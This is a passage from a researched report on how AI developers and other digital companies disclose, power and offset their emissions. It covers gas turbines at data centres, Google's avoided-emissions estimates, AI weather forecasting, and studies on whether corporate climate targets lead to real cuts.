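| OpenAI | None as of August 2026 | None as of August 2026 |
| Anthropic | None as of August 2026 | None as of August 2026 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | None in SpaceX's listing documents | None in SpaceX's listing documents |
| Mistral | A life-cycle study of one model | None in that study |
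| DeepSeek | Computing time for some models | None in its technical papers |
| Alibaba | Yearly company figures | Carbon-neutral operations by 2030 |
| Tencent | Yearly company figures | Carbon-neutral operations and supply chain by 2030 |
| Baidu | Yearly company figures | Carbon-neutral operations by 2030 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have started to prepare emissions figures because a Californian law requires large companies to report their scope 1 and 2 emissions from November 2026. Anthropic is measuring its footprint with Watershed, a carbon-accounting firm, and OpenAI is coordinating with its data-centre partners. The first reports may contain little because both companies could class their rented computing as scope 3, which California does not expect to require until 2027.

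### OpenAI and the power for Stargate

OpenAI's best-known energy figure comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He did not explain the method, so outsiders can't tell whether the average includes long reasoning tasks, idle machines or cooling. OpenAI has said more about electricity supply, and in October 2025 it urged the US government to aim for 100 GW of new generating capacity a year.

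The first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, has a grid connection and an on-site gas plant of about 360 MW. Altman acknowledged to visiting reporters in September 2025 that the site was burning gas, and said he hoped Stargate would come to rely on other sources. In Michigan, the utility DTE plans to supply a 1.4 GW Stargate site from the grid, with batteries that the project pays for.

OpenAI's own accounts might include little of the turbines' emissions. The developer Crusoe built the Abilene site and Oracle runs the servers, so OpenAI would ordinarily count those emissions only as scope 3.

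When Raimonde and Maxwell asked about climate, an OpenAI spokesperson mentioned a sustainability steering committee and the company's Stargate Community commitment. Under that commitment, OpenAI promises to build in ways that benefit local people, including by using little water and protecting local ecosystems, but a data centre could meet those terms while running on gas.

### Anthropic's promise on electricity prices

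Anthropic's promise is more detailed and concerns its neighbours' electricity bills. New data centres can raise bills because the grid needs new lines and substations and extra demand pushes up the price of power. In its statement on electricity prices, Anthropic promises to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to work to bring new power generation online to match their use. Until that generation is running, it will estimate how much its demand raises prices and cover the increase.

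This protects households from higher bills but does not limit emissions. Suppose Anthropic opens a data centre that draws a steady 1 GW. It could pay for a new gas plant, or for enough wind, solar, storage or nuclear power to cover every hour. Bills might stay the same either way, but the gas plant would emit about 3.5 Mt of carbon dioxide a year, at 0.4 tonnes per MWh, while the clean plants would emit almost none. Anthropic promises "net-new power generation" without specifying the source.

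As part of its promise, Anthropic is investing in systems that cut its data centres' power use when demand on the grid peaks. This could lower emissions somewhat, because utilities often turn to their least efficient plants at those times. However, Anthropic presents the measure as a way to hold down electricity prices and does not quantify it.

The promise also directly covers only data centres that Anthropic develops with partners. For leased capacity in existing data centres, Anthropic says only that it is exploring further ways to address its effect on prices.

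Anthropic has taken one explicitly climate-related step by joining Frontier, a group of companies that commit to buying carbon removal. Without an inventory of Anthropic's emissions, nobody can compare them with the carbon removal it buys.

### Gas in Anthropic's stock-market filings

Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose, to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, allows for climate goals but does not require them.

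The most relevant disclosure is in a risk section called "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints". Some of the planned data centres will run on their own on-site gas plants, and Anthropic's main worry is getting enough pipeline capacity to supply them, according to *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026) in Marcellus Drilling News, a gas industry trade publication. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) reports that Anthropic added in an amended filing on 2 November that it would bear the fuel costs at some of these sites.

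Paying for the fuel gives Anthropic a financial reason to use less of it, but this is a weak limit on emissions for a company whose revenue is growing many times over. On-site gas has other costs too. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* describes data-centre developers who wreck turbines because they lack experience running them.

The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had taken over orders for 1.7 GW of heavy-duty gas generators in a $3.4 billion deal. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) calls it the largest purchase of its kind by an AI company. The deal's adviser did not name the buyer.

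The filing also describes the climate as a threat to Anthropic. Heatmap's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power* (2026) lists Californian wildfires among the risks, along with a backlash over environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. Securities law requires companies to disclose what could hurt their investors, so a company can describe the danger of wildfires to its offices in detail without estimating its own emissions. Worland's *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* (2026) finds that the company is relying on gas for its expansion and saying little about what that means for the climate.

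According to OraCore's summary of Heatmap's reporting, Anthropic has no publicly known contract for clean power. The summary also cites data from the research firm Cleanview, in which xAI is the only one of Anthropic's peers whose data centres have a higher carbon intensity than Anthropic's. The ranking is second-hand, and Anthropic could easily correct any errors by publishing its own figures.

### xAI's gas turbines

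xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus, in Memphis in 2024. At the peak it had up to 35 gas turbines on trailers there, with a capacity of about 420 MW. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines totalling 247 MW.

The company then did much the same on a larger scale for Colossus 2, putting the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued in April 2026 under the federal Clean Air Act. It alleges that xAI unlawfully installed and ran dozens of turbines there, as Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit* reports. The alleged emissions are more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog, and formaldehyde can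 cause cancer.

xAI's defence is that turbines on trailers are "mobile sources", which don't need the permits that a fixed power plant does. It also argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that Congress could not constitutionally let private groups enforce the act. Judge Debra Brown rejected all of these arguments on 30 October 2026, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) recounts. The ruling lets the case continue, but the judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

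The US Justice Department sided with xAI and tried to end the suit, but the judge rejected that attempt earlier in October, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from the environmental law group Earthjustice. xAI has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, arguing that the military relies on its Grok model for targeting. In a separate suit over noise from the power plant, xAI and SpaceX replied that several claims rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

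The company plans to remove the unpermitted turbines, but in July it said this would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*). Permanent turbines will replace them. Mississippi regulators approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, with a capacity of about 1.2 GW.

Switching to permanent turbines could greatly benefit the people of Southaven, because these turbines can have equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides. The equipment doesn't reduce carbon dioxide, so the site's greenhouse gas emissions might not fall even if the NAACP won its case and xAI obtained and obeyed every permit.

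None of the three developers has published an emissions estimate for its gas power, but the capacity figures allow a rough one. The estimates in the table assume that each plant runs at 60% of capacity, to allow for the spare turbines an off-grid site needs. They also assume that an efficient plant emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh and a simpler one emits 0.6.

| Gas power | Capacity | Electricity a year | Carbon dioxide a year |
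|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's site in Abilene | about 0.36 GW | 1.9 TWh | 0.8–1.1 Mt |
| xAI's permanent plant in Southaven | about 1.2 GW | 6.3 TWh | 2.5–3.8 Mt |
| Generators reportedly for Anthropic | 1.7 GW | 8.9 TWh | 3.6–5.4 Mt |

The Abilene plant may run much less than this if the site uses it mainly as backup. The generators reported for Anthropic would emit more than Google's combined scope 1 and market-based scope 2 emissions in 2025 (2.9 Mt). Anthropic, which has never published an emissions inventory, may therefore soon be responsible for emissions on the same scale as Google, which has reported its emissions for well over a decade.

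### Mistral, the Chinese developers and Nvidia

Mistral's life-cycle study is more informative than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has released about a single model, but it does not cover the company's total emissions. Mistral also benefits from French power, which is mostly nuclear and emits only about 0.025 tonnes per MWh. It is building up a data centre near Paris with an initial capacity of 40 MW. A year at full load would cause about 9,000 tonnes of emissions from electricity, compared with about 140,000 tonnes if the site ran on gas power.

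The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published enough data for a partial estimate of its training emissions. It reported that training its V3 model took 2.79 million hours on Nvidia's H800 processors, which draw up to 0.7 kilowatts each. At that maximum, the processors would use about 2 GWh, which would produce roughly 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on the average Chinese grid. The estimate omits cooling, the rest of the servers, failed experiments and all use of the model since training.

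Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are older, listed companies with cloud businesses, and their disclosures look more like Amazon's than DeepSeek's. All three promised in 2021 or early 2022 to be carbon neutral by 2030. Tencent's promise is the broadest because it includes the supply chain, which made up more than half of the 5.1 Mt of emissions it reported for 2021. Alibaba's promise covers only its own operations, and its target for the value chain is to halve emissions per unit of revenue, not in total.

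Carbon neutrality allows offsets, so the value of these promises depends on how much clean power the companies buy in a country that still relies heavily on coal. Even so, readers can track these companies' totals from year to year, which nobody can do for OpenAI.

Nvidia sells most of the processors that these developers use. It buys renewable power for its own offices and data centres, but other companies make its chips and its customers run them, so nearly all its emissions are in scope 3. Nvidia has set a target to cut emissions from the use of its products by 75% per unit of computing by its fiscal year 2030. Even if it meets this target, total emissions from that use will rise if customers do more than four times as much computing on its chips.

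### Two hundred digital companies

*Greening Digital Companies 2026* is the fullest comparison of the wider industry. It is the fifth joint report by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, and the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on the Sustainable Development Goals. The report uses public data to assess what 200 telecoms, IT and electronics companies disclose and promise, how they plan to keep those promises, and whether their emissions are falling.

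IT-Online gives the main results, which are for 2024:

| Measure | Companies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Have a near-term target for scopes 1 and 2 | 151 |
| Have a scientifically validated target | 114 |
| Are on track for their target | 85 |
| Have a comprehensive transition plan | 81 |
| Report buying 100% renewable electricity | 25 |

A comprehensive plan had to include a strategy, steps for carrying it out, a way of engaging others such as suppliers, targets with measures of progress, and clear responsibility within the company. This was the first edition to look at such plans. More companies were on track for a target than had a comprehensive plan for meeting one, so some of the progress may come more from cleaner grids or easy early cuts than from planning.

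The figure of 85 also makes the sector look better than it is, because the targets cover only scopes 1 and 2. Among companies that disclose scope 3, it accounts for 76% of total emissions. A company can therefore be on track to meet its targets while its scope 3 emissions grow, as Google's did in 2025. Only 47% of the companies reported all the relevant parts of scope 3.

The sector's operational emissions rose by 1.2% in 2024, to 301 Mt. Between 2020 and 2024, fourteen large telecoms operators cut their operational emissions by 11%, while those of four leading AI and cloud providers rose by as much as 139%. Growth in AI is the most likely reason for the difference, though the cloud companies were also expanding their older services. The data don't cover 2025, when the building boom sped up.

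### Environmental harm among the risks of AI

A company can publish its emissions without connecting them to AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looked for that connection as part of a broader study of how large companies discuss the risks of AI. It covered 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model checked every passage that mentioned AI against a list of 24 risks, including environmental harm, and human reviewers confirmed the results. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

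Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, compared with an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Environmental harm was one of 19 risks that made up the rest, even though most very large companies already have a sustainability report in which they could mention it.

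The method probably misses some relevant disclosure, because it would not count even a detailed table of data-centre emissions if the table never mentioned AI. The sample also includes only companies that were listed on a stock market in December 2025, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The study is therefore better evidence about AI's customers, and about developers such as Google and Microsoft, than about the companies that disclose the least.

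### Who should answer for rented computing?

Young developers can reasonably argue that they should be judged through their suppliers. When Anthropic rents servers from Amazon, Amazon chooses the site, signs the power contracts and holds the meter readings. Amazon already reports the emissions and has pledged to reach net zero. Counting the same emissions against Anthropic might only add paperwork, while pressure on Amazon would affect all of its customers at once. A young company may also have few staff who know how to compile an emissions inventory.

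The argument holds for part of the total. Emissions from rented computing can be split into three factors:

Emissions = computing used × electricity per unit of computing × emissions per MWh

Emissions depend on how much computing a developer uses, how much electricity that computing takes, and the emissions from generating each unit of electricity. The developer decides the first. It shares control of the second with its supplier, because it can design more efficient models, and the supplier controls most of the third. If a cloud company cuts emissions per unit of electricity by 15% while a developer's computing needs three times as much electricity, emissions rise to 3 × 0.85 = 2.55 times their old level. The supplier could still truthfully report progress on everything it controls, which doesn't include how much computing the developer orders.

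Those orders now determine what gets built. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) shows that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. Other companies will carry the buildings on their balance sheets, but they can borrow for them because Anthropic has promised to pay. Some of its power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its leases on chips. Anthropic is a large enough tenant to ask for clean power in its contracts, and many of the sites would not exist without its business.

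Anthropic is also moving away from the arrangement the defence describes. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres, and at sites with dedicated gas plants it will have some influence over all three factors.

A developer can be judged by its supplier's emissions only if the supplier publishes them, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do. Anthropic also pays billions of dollars for computing at SpaceX's Colossus data centres, for which SpaceX has published no emissions figures. Some of the turbines at those sites lacked air permits in August. Asked about this, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was engaging with community members and officials in Memphis, including the mayor.

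## What AI companies say they contribute to climate action

A company's own emissions are only part of its effect on the climate. An AI developer could serve Goal 13 while its own emissions rise, if its products cut other people's emissions by more than that increase or give enough people warning of floods and storms.

Google has made the most detailed case for AI's climate benefits. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes et al., 2026), a paper by five Google executives, argues that AI's environmental benefits will "vastly outweigh its costs" if people develop and use it responsibly. The argument has force, because if Google emitted 14.5 Mt in 2025 but helped others avoid 41 Mt, the climate was better off.

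### Avoided and enabled emissions

Google estimates that efficient hardware, efficient software and clean-power contracts avoided 58 Mt of emissions in its own operations and supply chain in 2025. It also estimates that nine of its products enabled others to cut 41 Mt that year. According to Brandt, Google's footprint would have been five times larger without the 58 Mt reduction, and the 41 Mt is roughly three times its actual footprint.

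Both estimates use the same subtraction:

Avoided emissions = emissions in an imagined case without the product or measure − actual emissions

The result depends heavily on the imagined case, or baseline. Suppose a mapping tool helps installers put solar panels on 10,000 roofs, and the panels on each roof save 3 tonnes of emissions from the grid a year:

| What would have happened without the tool | Avoided emissions a year |
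|---|---|
| No household would have installed panels | 30,000 tonnes |
| Nine in ten households would have installed them anyway | 3,000 tonnes |
| All would have installed them, but in worse positions that yield 4% less power | 1,200 tonnes |

The number of panels on the roofs is the same in every row, but the highest estimate is 25 times the lowest.

Google's Solar API, a real tool of this type, estimates from aerial images how much solar power a roof could produce. Google said it would help partners cut 6 Mt of emissions in 2024, about 6,000 times the emissions from running it. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a review of such claims, found from the footnotes that the 6 Mt was all the emissions the panels avoided, as in the first row of the table. Google worded the claim carefully, but it included all 6 Mt in the 26 Mt of cuts that it said its products enabled that year. If only a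 tenth of the panels depended on the tool, that total would fall to 20.6 Mt.

The baseline for fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps is more convincing, because it is the fastest route, which many drivers would probably have taken otherwise. When a driver takes a fuel-efficient route, Google compares the fuel used with the amount its model predicts for the fastest one. Google estimated a saving of 2.7 Mt in 2024 this way. The calculation relies on modelled fuel use, and no third party has verified it. Google acknowledged in 2023 that its data may be "several steps removed" from what people do, so it has to rely partly on inference and judgement.

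A controlled trial gives better evidence than an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, because it measures that outcome in a control group. American Airlines tested Google's forecasts on 2,400 transatlantic flights to see if pilots could avoid creating contrails, the line-shaped clouds behind aircraft that cause about 35% of aviation's warming. Flights that followed the avoidance plans formed contrails at a 62% lower rate than the control group. The average effect of offering the plans is probably smaller, since the 62% figure excludes flights that didn't follow them.

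The rise from 26 Mt in 2024 to 41 Mt in 2025 is also a poor measure of progress, because Google's *2025 Environmental Report* (2025) covered five products and the next report covered nine, including contrail forecasts and Waymo's driverless taxis. Google hopes to help others cut a billion tonnes a year by 2030, about 24 times the 2025 figure.

Google's figure of 58 Mt of avoided emissions is better evidence of how efficient the company has become than of what it would otherwise have emitted. In 2025, clean-power contracts lowered Alphabet's scope 2 emissions from 15.1 Mt to 2.8 Mt. If Google valued the contracts in the same way for its avoided emissions, they account for about 12 Mt of the 58 Mt, and efficiency accounts for the other 46 Mt, which is three times Alphabet's location-based electricity emissions. Without efficient chips and software, Google would have needed several times as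 much electricity to do the same computing, and would surely have done much less of it.

### Why companies can't subtract these savings

Subtracting 58 Mt from Google's 14.5 Mt would count the savings from the efficient chips and clean-power contracts twice, because the 14.5 Mt already reflects them.

Subtracting the 41 Mt of savings from Google's total would give minus 26.5 Mt, in a year when Google's emissions rose. Those savings already appear in others' emissions accounts. If a delivery company burns less diesel because of Google Maps, its scope 1 emissions fall. If Google also subtracted that saving from its total, the world's emissions would look lower than they are.

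Avoided emissions also tend to grow with the company. If Google doubled its computing with the same equipment and power supply, its actual and avoided emissions would both roughly double. A target that let Google subtract avoided emissions from actual emissions would reward it for growing.

For these reasons, accountants keep such estimates out of a company's emissions inventory. GHG Management Institute's *A reporting statement for corporate mitigation intervention impacts* (2026) describes a separate statement for them, where they count as a contribution that complements the company's own emissions cuts.

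The UN expert group's conditions and the SBTi's rules both allow Google to publish its 41 Mt estimate but not to count it toward the company's target of halving emissions. Google leaves both estimates out of its emissions total.

### Forecasts for the whole economy

In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 Mt in 2035 if companies and households adopted them widely. The assumptions in IEA's *AI and climate change* include a 5–10% gain in transport efficiency from better routes and driving, and potential energy savings of around 10% from better control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning in buildings with management systems. The reduction is equivalent to about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The estimate could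 be too low because it excludes any scientific breakthroughs that AI makes possible.

In *Green and Intelligent* (2025), the climate economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues calculated a higher figure. They found that AI could cut emissions from power, food and transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2e a year by 2035. The figure is higher partly because it includes food and assumes that AI will help low-carbon products, such as alternatives to meat, spread faster. Vahdat and colleagues note that Stern's team also expects data centres and AI to add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. The net saving would therefore be 1.6 to 5.0 billion tonnes.

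On these figures, AI could benefit the climate even if most of the hoped-for savings never happen. The IEA's 2026 projection puts emissions from data centres' electricity use at about 350 Mt in 2035, a quarter of the potential 1,400 Mt saving. In the agency's earlier rapid-growth case, which IEA analysts described in RiEnergia, those emissions reach 500 Mt, and a little over a third of the saving would offset them. The comparison omits emissions from making chips and building data centres, but it also counts the emissions of conventional data centres as AI's. This comparison is probably the companies' best argument about AI as a whole.

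The companies are already building the data centres, but the savings depend on what millions of other people do later. The summary site illuminem quotes the IEA's warning that the total effect "could be marginal" unless governments and companies create the right conditions. The IEA also found that only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups had gone to AI-focused firms.

The IEA remains positive about AI's potential in its 2026 update. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports the agency's estimate that existing applications could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or around 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if deployment grows. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. But AI's energy use is growing faster than the use of these applications.

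Even if all the forecast savings came true, most of the necessary emissions cuts would remain. UNEP's lowest-overshoot scenario requires world emissions to fall by about 26 billion tonnes between 2025 and 2035. The IEA's 1,400 Mt would be about 5% of that and the Stern estimate 12% to 21%, though these percentages are rough because the baselines differ. The IEA says AI is "not a silver bullet". Neither forecast divides the savings among developers, so neither can be used to measure how much Google or OpenAI has contributed.

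### The evidence behind the claims

Google used to cite a different forecast, that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. Joshi traced it to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated the figure from its experience with clients. Google still cited it in an April 2025 policy paper aimed at the European Union.

For the 2026 review, which the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels published, Joshi collected 154 claims that AI reduces emissions. They came from eight sources by Google, Microsoft, the IEA and Stern's team. Joshi recorded the strongest evidence cited for each:

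| Strongest evidence cited | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic papers | 26% |
| Company publications | 29% |
| News media, non-profits, institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |
| None | 36% |

The IEA cited many academic papers, but some of its other references were weak. Its source for the claim that AI can prevent up to half of building material waste was the website of a cost-estimating company, where Joshi found no evidence for the figure. Its source for a 5% fuel saving by the cruise operator Carnival was a website that named no human authors.

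Joshi also found that 150 of the claims were about what he calls traditional AI, such as weather prediction, image recognition and generative models built for one narrow task. Only four, all from a 2023 Microsoft playbook, involved general-purpose generative tools such as chatbots, and one of those was simply that an AI assistant helps programmers write code faster. Yet Joshi cites scenarios by the energy company Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. A company could therefore keep most of the tools that help the climate without expanding its chatbots.

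Joshi's review is strong evidence that companies document their claims poorly, but weaker evidence that the benefits are small. A claim without a citation may still be true, particularly if the company has private data on its own product. Joshi counted claims rather than tonnes of emissions, so a minor example weighs as much as a major one. He also did not test the models behind the IEA and Stern forecasts. Developers can also argue that income from chatbots helps pay for chips and research that other kinds of AI use.

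Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025) call AI's long-term net effect on emissions "a contested issue" in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, a report on AI in sustainability research that Google DeepMind helped to fund. They are optimistic about AI's value to science, but note that rebound effects could increase the harm to the climate even as AI becomes more efficient.

### Rebound effects

A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency makes something cheaper or easier and people use more of it. For driving, the calculation is:

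Fuel use compared with before = (1 − saving per kilometre) × (1 + growth in distance driven)

Suppose better routes cut fuel use per kilometre by 5%. If people then drive 2% further, total fuel use is 0.95 × 1.02 = 0.969 of its old level, so they save about 3% instead of 5%. If they drive 6% further, total fuel use is 0.95 × 1.06 = 1.007 of its old level, a slight increase.

A trip in an electric driverless taxi, such as a Waymo, probably cuts emissions if it replaces a drive in a petrol car, but adds to them if the passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a bus that was running anyway.

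Most estimates suggest that direct rebound reduces savings but does not cancel them. Sorrell, Dimitropoulos and Sommerville reviewed studies of household energy use in *Empirical estimates of the direct rebound effect* (2009) and concluded that direct rebound should generally be less than 30% in rich countries. Taking 30% off the IEA's 1,400 Mt would leave 980 Mt, still well above the projected emissions from data centres.

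Wider effects are harder to measure. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of targeted advertising, which leads people to buy more, and AI itself. More efficient chips made computing cheaper, which helped AI spread through the economy and drove up demand for computing. Demand might have grown quickly anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from efficiency. But AI's history is a reason to doubt that efficiency alone will lower total energy use.

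### AI in oil and gas production

Oil companies can also use AI to model underground reservoirs, decide where to drill and run equipment remotely. Kunkel and colleagues cite an industry analysis in which AI and other digital tools lower the cost of producing oil and gas by 10% to 20%. Lower costs make more fields profitable, and cheaper fuel encourages people to burn more of it. Kunkel and colleagues also cite a study that found the digital sector invested four times as much in oil and gas in 2022 as in renewable and nuclear energy.

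In 2019, ExxonMobil gave a rare figure for one such project, saying it expected Microsoft's cloud and data tools to support production growth of up to 50,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2025 in the Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico. At about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide a barrel, burning that much fuel would emit roughly 7 Mt a year, over a third of Microsoft's own reported emissions in fiscal 2025. This estimate has the same weakness as Google's 41 Mt, because other producers might have supplied some of that oil anyway.

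AI can also reduce the oil and gas industry's emissions, for instance by detecting methane leaks. In 2020, Google said it would no longer build custom AI tools for extraction. But a company that wants credit for the emissions its products help others avoid should also count the emissions its products help cause. Google's total covers only nine products that it expects to reduce emissions, so it doesn't measure the net effect of everything Google sells.

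### Flood, storm and monsoon forecasts

Forecasting floods and storms is the companies' most direct contribution to Goal 13, whose targets include disaster resilience and early warning. Forecasts are also easier to evaluate than avoided emissions, because anyone can compare them with what happened.

Google's Flood Hub forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead. It covers areas with more than two billion people across around 150 countries. An area is covered if Google produces forecasts of significant floods there, so the population figure doesn't measure how many people received a warning. In 2024 Google issued more than 1,100 flood alerts, and over 33 million users viewed them. In 2026 it added forecasts of urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead.

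The forecasts are most valuable on rivers without gauges, which are common in poor countries. Nearing and colleagues at Google tested their model on such rivers in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (2024). Its forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead were about as reliable as a leading global system's same-day estimates, or more so. The extra days could give people time to move their families and animals.

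AI has also improved hurricane forecasts. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model is about as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to 6 September. The model's errors in predicting a storm's path were up to 30% smaller at five days, and it predicted strength about as well. The comparison covers few storms because the season was not over, but the center ranks the model among its best tools.

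In the summer of 2025, 38 million Indian farmers received monsoon forecasts that drew on another Google model, NeuralGCM. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024) provides experimental evidence that such forecasts are useful. Burlig and colleagues gave farmers in some Indian villages a forecast of when the monsoon would start, though not one from Google's model. Farmers changed how much land they planted and how much they spent on it, depending on whether the forecast was better or worse than they had expected.

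Much less is known about how many lives or how much property AI forecasts have saved. The Global Commission on Adaptation estimated in *Adapt Now* (2019) that 24 hours' warning of a storm or heatwave can cut the damage by 30%, but this compares having a warning with having none. Where a good weather service already exists, AI adds only any improvement over the existing forecast. People also have to receive the warning, trust it and have somewhere safe to go. Most of the long fall in the world's death rate from disasters came before AI forecasts were in wide use, so AI can explain little of it.

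If AI forecasts save many lives, the effect could eventually appear in the disaster statistics for target 13.1. Even without a count of lives saved, the accuracy of Google's flood and hurricane models is good evidence that the company contributes to the goal's aims. These specialised models can't help Google meet an emissions target, but they need far less computing than chatbots, so Google could keep improving them even if it slowed its data-centre expansion.

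## Whether anything holds companies to their pledges

Google, Microsoft and Meta's 2030 targets are four years away, so nobody knows yet what would happen if the companies missed them. Earlier targets offer some evidence. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, published in *Nature Climate Change* in January 2025, Lu, Kim and Jiang followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. All of them had reported their targets to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies.

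### Targets that ended in 2020

| What the company reported | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It met its target | 633 | 61% |
| It missed its target | 88 | 8% |
| Nothing about the outcome | 320 | 31% |

Companies can drop their targets, as Finnair did. In 2017 the airline promised to cut its emissions intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. Its 2020 financial statements did not mention that target but announced two new ones, for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

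The researchers could check 117 of the vanished targets because these were for absolute emissions, and 63% of them would have failed. If the same share of all 320 failed, about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, or 28% instead of the 8% that said they did. Even 28% may make the companies' efforts look better than they were, since the pandemic cut travel and production in 2020 and probably helped some of them meet their targets.

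The missed targets drew little attention. Lu and her co-authors found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 acknowledged that the target was incomplete, and 16 of those said plainly that they had missed it. The press covered three of the 88. The researchers found that missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, trading volumes, shareholder proposals, the tone of news coverage or environmental ratings. A modest effect could go undetected in a sample of 88, but a severe penalty would probably have shown up.

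New targets attracted wide coverage and earned better scores from rating agencies. A company could therefore gain from announcing a target and lose very little by missing it. NewClimate Institute describes this as a system that rewards ambition over action.

The large AI developers get far more attention than most companies in the study. Reporters write about Google's and Microsoft's emissions every year, and Meta's statement that it may move its 2030 date was reported immediately. Yet all four companies have kept expanding their data centres through several years of critical coverage. Publicity has so far not made them keep to their targets, though it may make it harder for them to drop one quietly.

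### Whether setting a target leads to cuts

A target could still be useful if companies cut their emissions more because of it, even when they fall short. This is hard to measure because companies that set targets tend to be better managed on climate already. Researchers therefore look for similar companies without a target and compare the changes:

Effect of the target = change in emissions at companies that set one − change at similar companies that had not

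If emissions fall by 10% in the first group and by 8% in the second, the target gets credit for two percentage points.

*Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) applied this method to large companies, most in high-emitting industries. Of 1,972 such companies, 70 had a long-term net-zero commitment in 2019 and 1,236 had one in 2024. Matching companies by size, emissions, region, sector and quality of climate management left 906 for the main comparison.

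Emissions seemed to fall slightly after a company made the commitment, particularly after two or three years, but the margin of error always included zero, so the data are consistent with either a modest cut or none. The companies did get better at demanding tasks such as long-range climate planning, though the improvement often began the year before the announcement. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that the commitments are neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative. Their emissions data end in 2023, which is too early to show the slow effects that a 2050 goal might have.

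SBTi validation doesn't clearly improve companies' carbon performance. Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025), in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, studied more than 700 companies and found no significant overall effect from validated targets. A small group of early adopters did improve after four or five years. Companies that were already among the cleanest fifth or quarter in their industries also cut emissions faster after validation, while the worst performers did not improve.

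The SBTi's *The impact of setting science-based targets on businesses* is more favourable. It cites several studies in which companies with validated targets cut emissions more than their peers, and early research in which they spent 60–64% more a year on climate projects. It also reports that 86% of companies said their target had sped up their cuts. According to ESG Dive, that figure comes from 171 companies that had held a validated target for over two years. The sample did not include companies that had left the SBTi or been removed from it, and 95% of respondents said their reputation had benefited, so they had some reason to speak well of the scheme.

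When the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) removes a company's commitment, the reason is usually a missed deadline. In March 2024 it marked the net-zero commitments of more than 200 companies, including Microsoft, as removed because they had not submitted targets within two years. In an SBTi survey about the obstacles, companies most often named scope 3 emissions, the indirect emissions from their supply chains and the use of their products. Removal changes a company's entry in a public database and carries no other penalty. A company that keeps its target but misses it also faces little penalty, since the SBTi asks only for "best efforts".

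### Investors, customers and employees

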